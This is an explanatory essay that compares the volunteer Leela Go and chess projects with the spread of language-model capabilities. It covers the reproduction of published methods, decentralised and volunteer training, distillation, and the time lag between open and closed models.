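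Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, rebuilt a strong Go program while on sabbatical. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026, he said that AI coding tools had made it possible to do for "a few thousand dollars of rented compute" what had once taken DeepMind a whole team and millions of dollars. In *AutoGo*, the project's public code, the user asks Anthropic's model Claude to run experiments and then helps it interpret the results. Language models can replace much of a programming team's work, but they explain less of the fall in the computing power needed, since by 2019 Wu had already cut the computation for training to about a fiftieth of ELF's without them.

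Jang reports that the best AutoGo network wins 77% of its games, a lead of about 210 Elo, against a KataGo network released in April 2026 that was one of the strongest available at the time. If the result holds up, AutoGo is far stronger than Leela Zero was. But Jang does not give either side's search time per move, and KataGo's developers estimate that doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 Elo, so a twofold difference in search could account for the entire lead. KataGo's developers have since switched to transformers, which they describe as stronger than all their earlier networks.

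AutoGo also differs from DeepMind's programs. According to its website, it is based on the original AlphaGo, with ideas from AlphaGo Zero and KataGo. Unlike Pascutto in October 2017, Jang could start from nearly a decade of published improvements and download a superhuman opponent to test against.

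## How the cases are used in arguments about AI proliferation

People call diffusion proliferation when they consider it a risk, but a strong Go program can do very little harm. Vazquez Nunez describes something close to the worst case in an essay on Go after AlphaGo. In early 2018, the referee of an online European team championship accused a player of getting moves from a computer. Using the Leela projects to argue about dangerous AI therefore requires an analogy, which few people have drawn explicitly. Most writers cite the projects to show that outsiders can check a company's results or that volunteers can pool their computers.

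### Who cites the projects, and for what

Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, use Leela Chess Zero as a case study in checking research that a company has only partly disclosed. They argue that a crowd can reverse-engineer a withheld result, that this is much easier than producing the result originally, and that a copy made without the original code is better confirmation than one made with it. They expect such projects to become more common as computing gets cheaper, and suggest that policies could encourage them. They are writing about reproducibility, and they treat the spread of the method as a good thing.

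"Reverse engineering" overstates what the volunteers had to do. Tanksley and Wunsch write that DeepMind provided only the search and training algorithms and withheld the network architecture, but Pascutto had rebuilt the network from the AlphaGo Zero paper within two days. They later acknowledge that DeepMind gave "enough details" for others to build a similar system with some assumptions. Tian and colleagues also found important parameters that the 2018 AlphaZero paper had "left ambiguous". But filling in a few settings is much easier than working out an unknown design, so the Leela projects are weak evidence that a crowd could recover a method that a company had kept secret.

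The projects also come up in research on decentralised training, in which many parties train one model over the internet. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, list Leela Chess Zero as one of three projects they knew of that had used volunteers' computers to train neural networks, but add that the model itself trained on one central server. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, cite it among projects that use a parameter server, a central machine that combines weight updates from other computers. This isn't quite right, because Leela's volunteers send in games rather than updates, which is far easier. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2022), in *Training Transformers Together*, and Menon, Menon and Ahirwar (2024), in *Ravnest*, mention the project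 only in passing. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) says the volunteers' games removed the need for a large cluster in one place.

Gensyn, a company that promotes decentralised training, has a commercial interest in the precedent set by the Leela projects. Its paper *GPT@home* lists both among the successes of volunteer computing, then asks whether the approach could work for deep learning, even though both projects are deep learning. Gensyn acknowledges that volunteer projects are small by frontier standards. The cluster that trained GPT-4 had about three times the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins.

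Policy writers directly concerned with proliferation seem to prefer other examples. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use Folding@home as their precedent in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In a discussion of an essay by Karlsson, a commenter cites Shin, Kim and Kim for the claim that Leela Zero helped human players where AlphaGo had not, because it showed the reasoning behind a move. This argument concerns the benefits of open release and has little bearing on how long a secret lasts.

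### An argument from the Leela projects

Nobody seems to have published the obvious argument in full. It would go roughly like this:

1. The developer of a new capability publishes the method in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it.
2. Cheap hardware, pooled over the internet, can supply the computing power.
3. Enough skilled people want to do the work and give the result away.
4. Therefore, withholding the code and weights delays free access by months rather than years.

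This is a fair description of Go and chess, where the lags were about 6 to 18 months. All three premises are weaker for language models, but the conclusion has held up better than the premises.

### Methods that companies no longer publish

In 2020 the first premise held for language models about as well as it had for Go. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the architecture and main training settings, but the company kept the code and weights private. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to copy the model, based its settings on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for better ones. Language models also need a huge amount of text, but EleutherAI put together a large public dataset without funding, so data was probably not the main obstacle.

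Leading developers have since become more secretive. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't...* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the leading laboratories "have stopped publishing their advances". Hiding a method should slow imitators more than hiding weights does, but the delay can still be short. In 2024, OpenAI did not publish how it had trained its first reasoning model, but according to a commenter on the post, others copied the technique within a few months, sometimes for less than $5,000.

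These small budgets paid for further training of models that companies had already released, so they don't show that anyone could build a reasoning model from scratch for $5,000. DeepScaleR, one of the cheap copies, was competitive at school mathematics but, in the commenter's words, "hilariously awful" at everything else.

### Cheaper training and moving targets

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how falling costs spread a capability. The performance p that a developer gets for an investment i is

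$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where f_h converts dollars into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. One consequence is an access effect: a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. There is also a performance effect, since a given budget buys more performance than before. The developers with the most money therefore keep moving ahead while others reach the level they have left.

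Followers can catch up where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. Their paper is not about board games, but the idea extends to them fairly naturally. For someone who wants a teacher or an opponent, a Go program is near the ceiling of usefulness once it beats every human. Efficiency gains then matter almost entirely through the access effect, and KataGo's fifty-fold reduction in compute over ELF OpenGo is an extreme case. In engine tournaments, however, only relative strength counts, and Lc0 has fallen behind even though it is far better than any human.

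The volunteers also had fixed targets, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as DeepMind had published them. Language model developers keep improving their models, with no apparent limit, so someone who copies last year's best model is still a year behind.

How reassuring this is depends on the harm. If an attack requires a fixed level of ability, such as enough biological knowledge to help a novice make a pathogen, the access effect is enough to create the danger, and the leaders' further progress doesn't remove it. If attackers have to outdo a defender who also uses AI, the performance effect helps the defender. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their strongest models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

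### Why volunteers can't simply share out the training

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. On V100s running at a quarter to a third of their peak speed, that is roughly 250 to 300 GPU-years, or about 20 times the low estimate for Leela Zero and four times the figure for ELF. Supplying that much computation over a few years would have been difficult for volunteers but probably not impossible, and dividing the work among them was the harder problem.

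Leela's volunteers could play their games separately, but computers that share the ordinary training of a language model must average their updates before every new step. An update has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on a typical home connection of 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving one update at 32 bits per number takes

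$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32}{60 \times 10^6} \approx 7 \times 10^5\ \text{s} \approx 8\ \text{days}$$

Full training needs about 235,000 updates, which would take some 5,000 years. All of that is communication time, so adding volunteers would not shorten it, unlike Pascutto's estimate of 1,700 years for AlphaGo Zero, which fell with each person who joined.

Researchers have found ways around much of this. With a method called DiLoCo, each computer takes up to 500 steps alone before it averages its changes with the others, which would cut the 5,000 years to about 10. Rounding the updates to 4 bits would cut that to a little over one year. These methods reduce the model's quality somewhat, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.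 In the basic version of DiLoCo, every participant also has to hold the whole model in memory, which rules out home computers for a model of this size.

The early volunteer experiments were much smaller. Diskin and colleagues got 40 volunteers with 91 devices to train a Bengali language model in eight days, with some help from rented cloud processors. The model came close to a much larger one on one test and beat it on another. It had only 17 million parameters, less than half as many as Leela Zero's largest network, yet the average device exchanged about 7 gigabytes of data an hour, while a Leela Zero client uploads perhaps 2 megabytes of games an hour. The following year, Borzunov and colleagues trained an image generator with 37 outside volunteers. After two and a half months they had completed about 80% of the planned training, and the images were realistic for some prompts but had the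 wrong shapes for others.

These turnouts are similar in size to the group of a few dozen regular contributors that KataGo depends on, so the third premise is not hopeless. But chess and Go players had an unusually clear reason to help, because they wanted the program. Diskin and colleagues say that how best to recruit volunteers is an open question. Start-ups have taken over much of the effort, and Kryś and colleagues count about $145 million in venture capital raised by the most prominent ones.

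According to Epoch AI, the largest models produced by decentralised training as of December 2025 had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the computing used for frontier models had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks can gather enough hardware for this and thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

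At 20-fold growth, decentralised runs would use as much computing as the 2025 frontier models within about two and a half years, much sooner than they would catch up with the frontier as it advances. Better algorithms would let them reach the same performance even earlier. In the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) argued that decentralised training could upset policies that assume only a few companies can assemble enough computing power. Clark also predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Epoch AI reports that one of 72 billion was under way that month.

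Reinforcement learning for language models partly restores the division of work that suited Leela's volunteers. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Computers can generate attempts separately, much as Leela's clients play games, even with a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with more than 800 machines generating attempts.

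INTELLECT-2 still falls well short of a Leela project for language models. It started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained and released, so only the last stage of training was decentralised. The machines generating attempts used about four times as much computing as the ones doing the training, whereas in the Leela projects nearly all the computing went into games. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they aren't sure that decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

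### From GPT-3 to today's open weights

GPT-3 is probably the closest language-model counterpart to AlphaGo Zero, because OpenAI published the method in May 2020 and withheld the weights. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, about seven months later, and several other developers had comparable models within a year or two. Public access took much longer. Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, and even then researchers had to apply for the full-size model's weights.

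EleutherAI was the closest equivalent to the Leela volunteers. In February 2022, 21 months after the GPT-3 paper, it released a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Training the model took less than a third of the computing used for GPT-3, on graphics cards that a cloud company provided for free, and it performed worse than GPT-3. Leela Zero, by comparison, had been superhuman for at least five months by the time 21 months had passed since the AlphaGo Zero paper. The access effect was already visible in training costs, though. OPT-175B's final training run probably cost less than $2 million, while GPT-3's had cost roughly $12 million, and newer chips account for most of the difference.

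Since then the lag has shortened, even though frontier models now use more than a thousand times as much computing as GPT-3 did. CFG's *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI finding that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The forum post on scenario models puts Epoch AI's 2025 estimate at about one year. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) also describes Chinese AI as closing the capability gap.

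Open models now come from companies that train them and give the weights away, because training takes far more computing than volunteers can supply. The venture capital firm a16z, which has investments to promote, reports in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. A study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models, put open Chinese models at up to 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025. A company had already released a model this way in Go, where the first free superhuman network came from Facebook.

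Distillation is the other main route. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to reproduce them. Leela Zero's volunteers did something similar with games played by ELF's networks, but they needed Facebook to release the weights first. With language models, access to the answers is enough, and companies sell that access. DeepMind never let the public query AlphaZero, so it withheld more than a company that keeps its weights secret but sells access to its model.

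Kryś and colleagues list distillation among the possible major drivers of proliferation, alongside better algorithms, more efficient hardware and decentralised training. A company could make distillation harder by restricting access to its models, but it would also lose customers.

### Will the gap widen?

Aschenbrenner expected "far more divergence" between closed and open models within a couple of years, because the best algorithms would be secret and training would be ever more expensive. Pilz and colleagues also expect large investors to extend their lead through bigger budgets and private improvements in algorithms. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can quickly adopt any advance in decentralised training that proves useful to them.

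The opposite view is that the gap will stay small or disappear. A Lawfare article calls it plausible that there will be no meaningful gap between open and closed models, and CFG describes open models catching up soon after each new closed release. So far the evidence favours this view, at least when the gap is measured in months. Comparisons of released models have not shown the divergence that Aschenbrenner forecast.

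But those comparisons leave out models the leading companies have trained but not yet released. The short lag also depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, which could stop giving their weights away. If they did, volunteers could keep using the old models but probably couldn't train successors at the same level.

The same lag can also matter more when progress is faster. In the discussion under the forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, argued that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, a year is "so long that it means irrelevance". He argued that the leaders' much stronger systems would probably detect and stop anyone misusing an older open model. The post's author replied that by 2029 the public would have the abilities that alarm developers in 2028, whatever the leaders had built in the meantime. Both assumed a lag of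 about a year but disagreed about whether a stronger AI can reliably defend against a weaker one.
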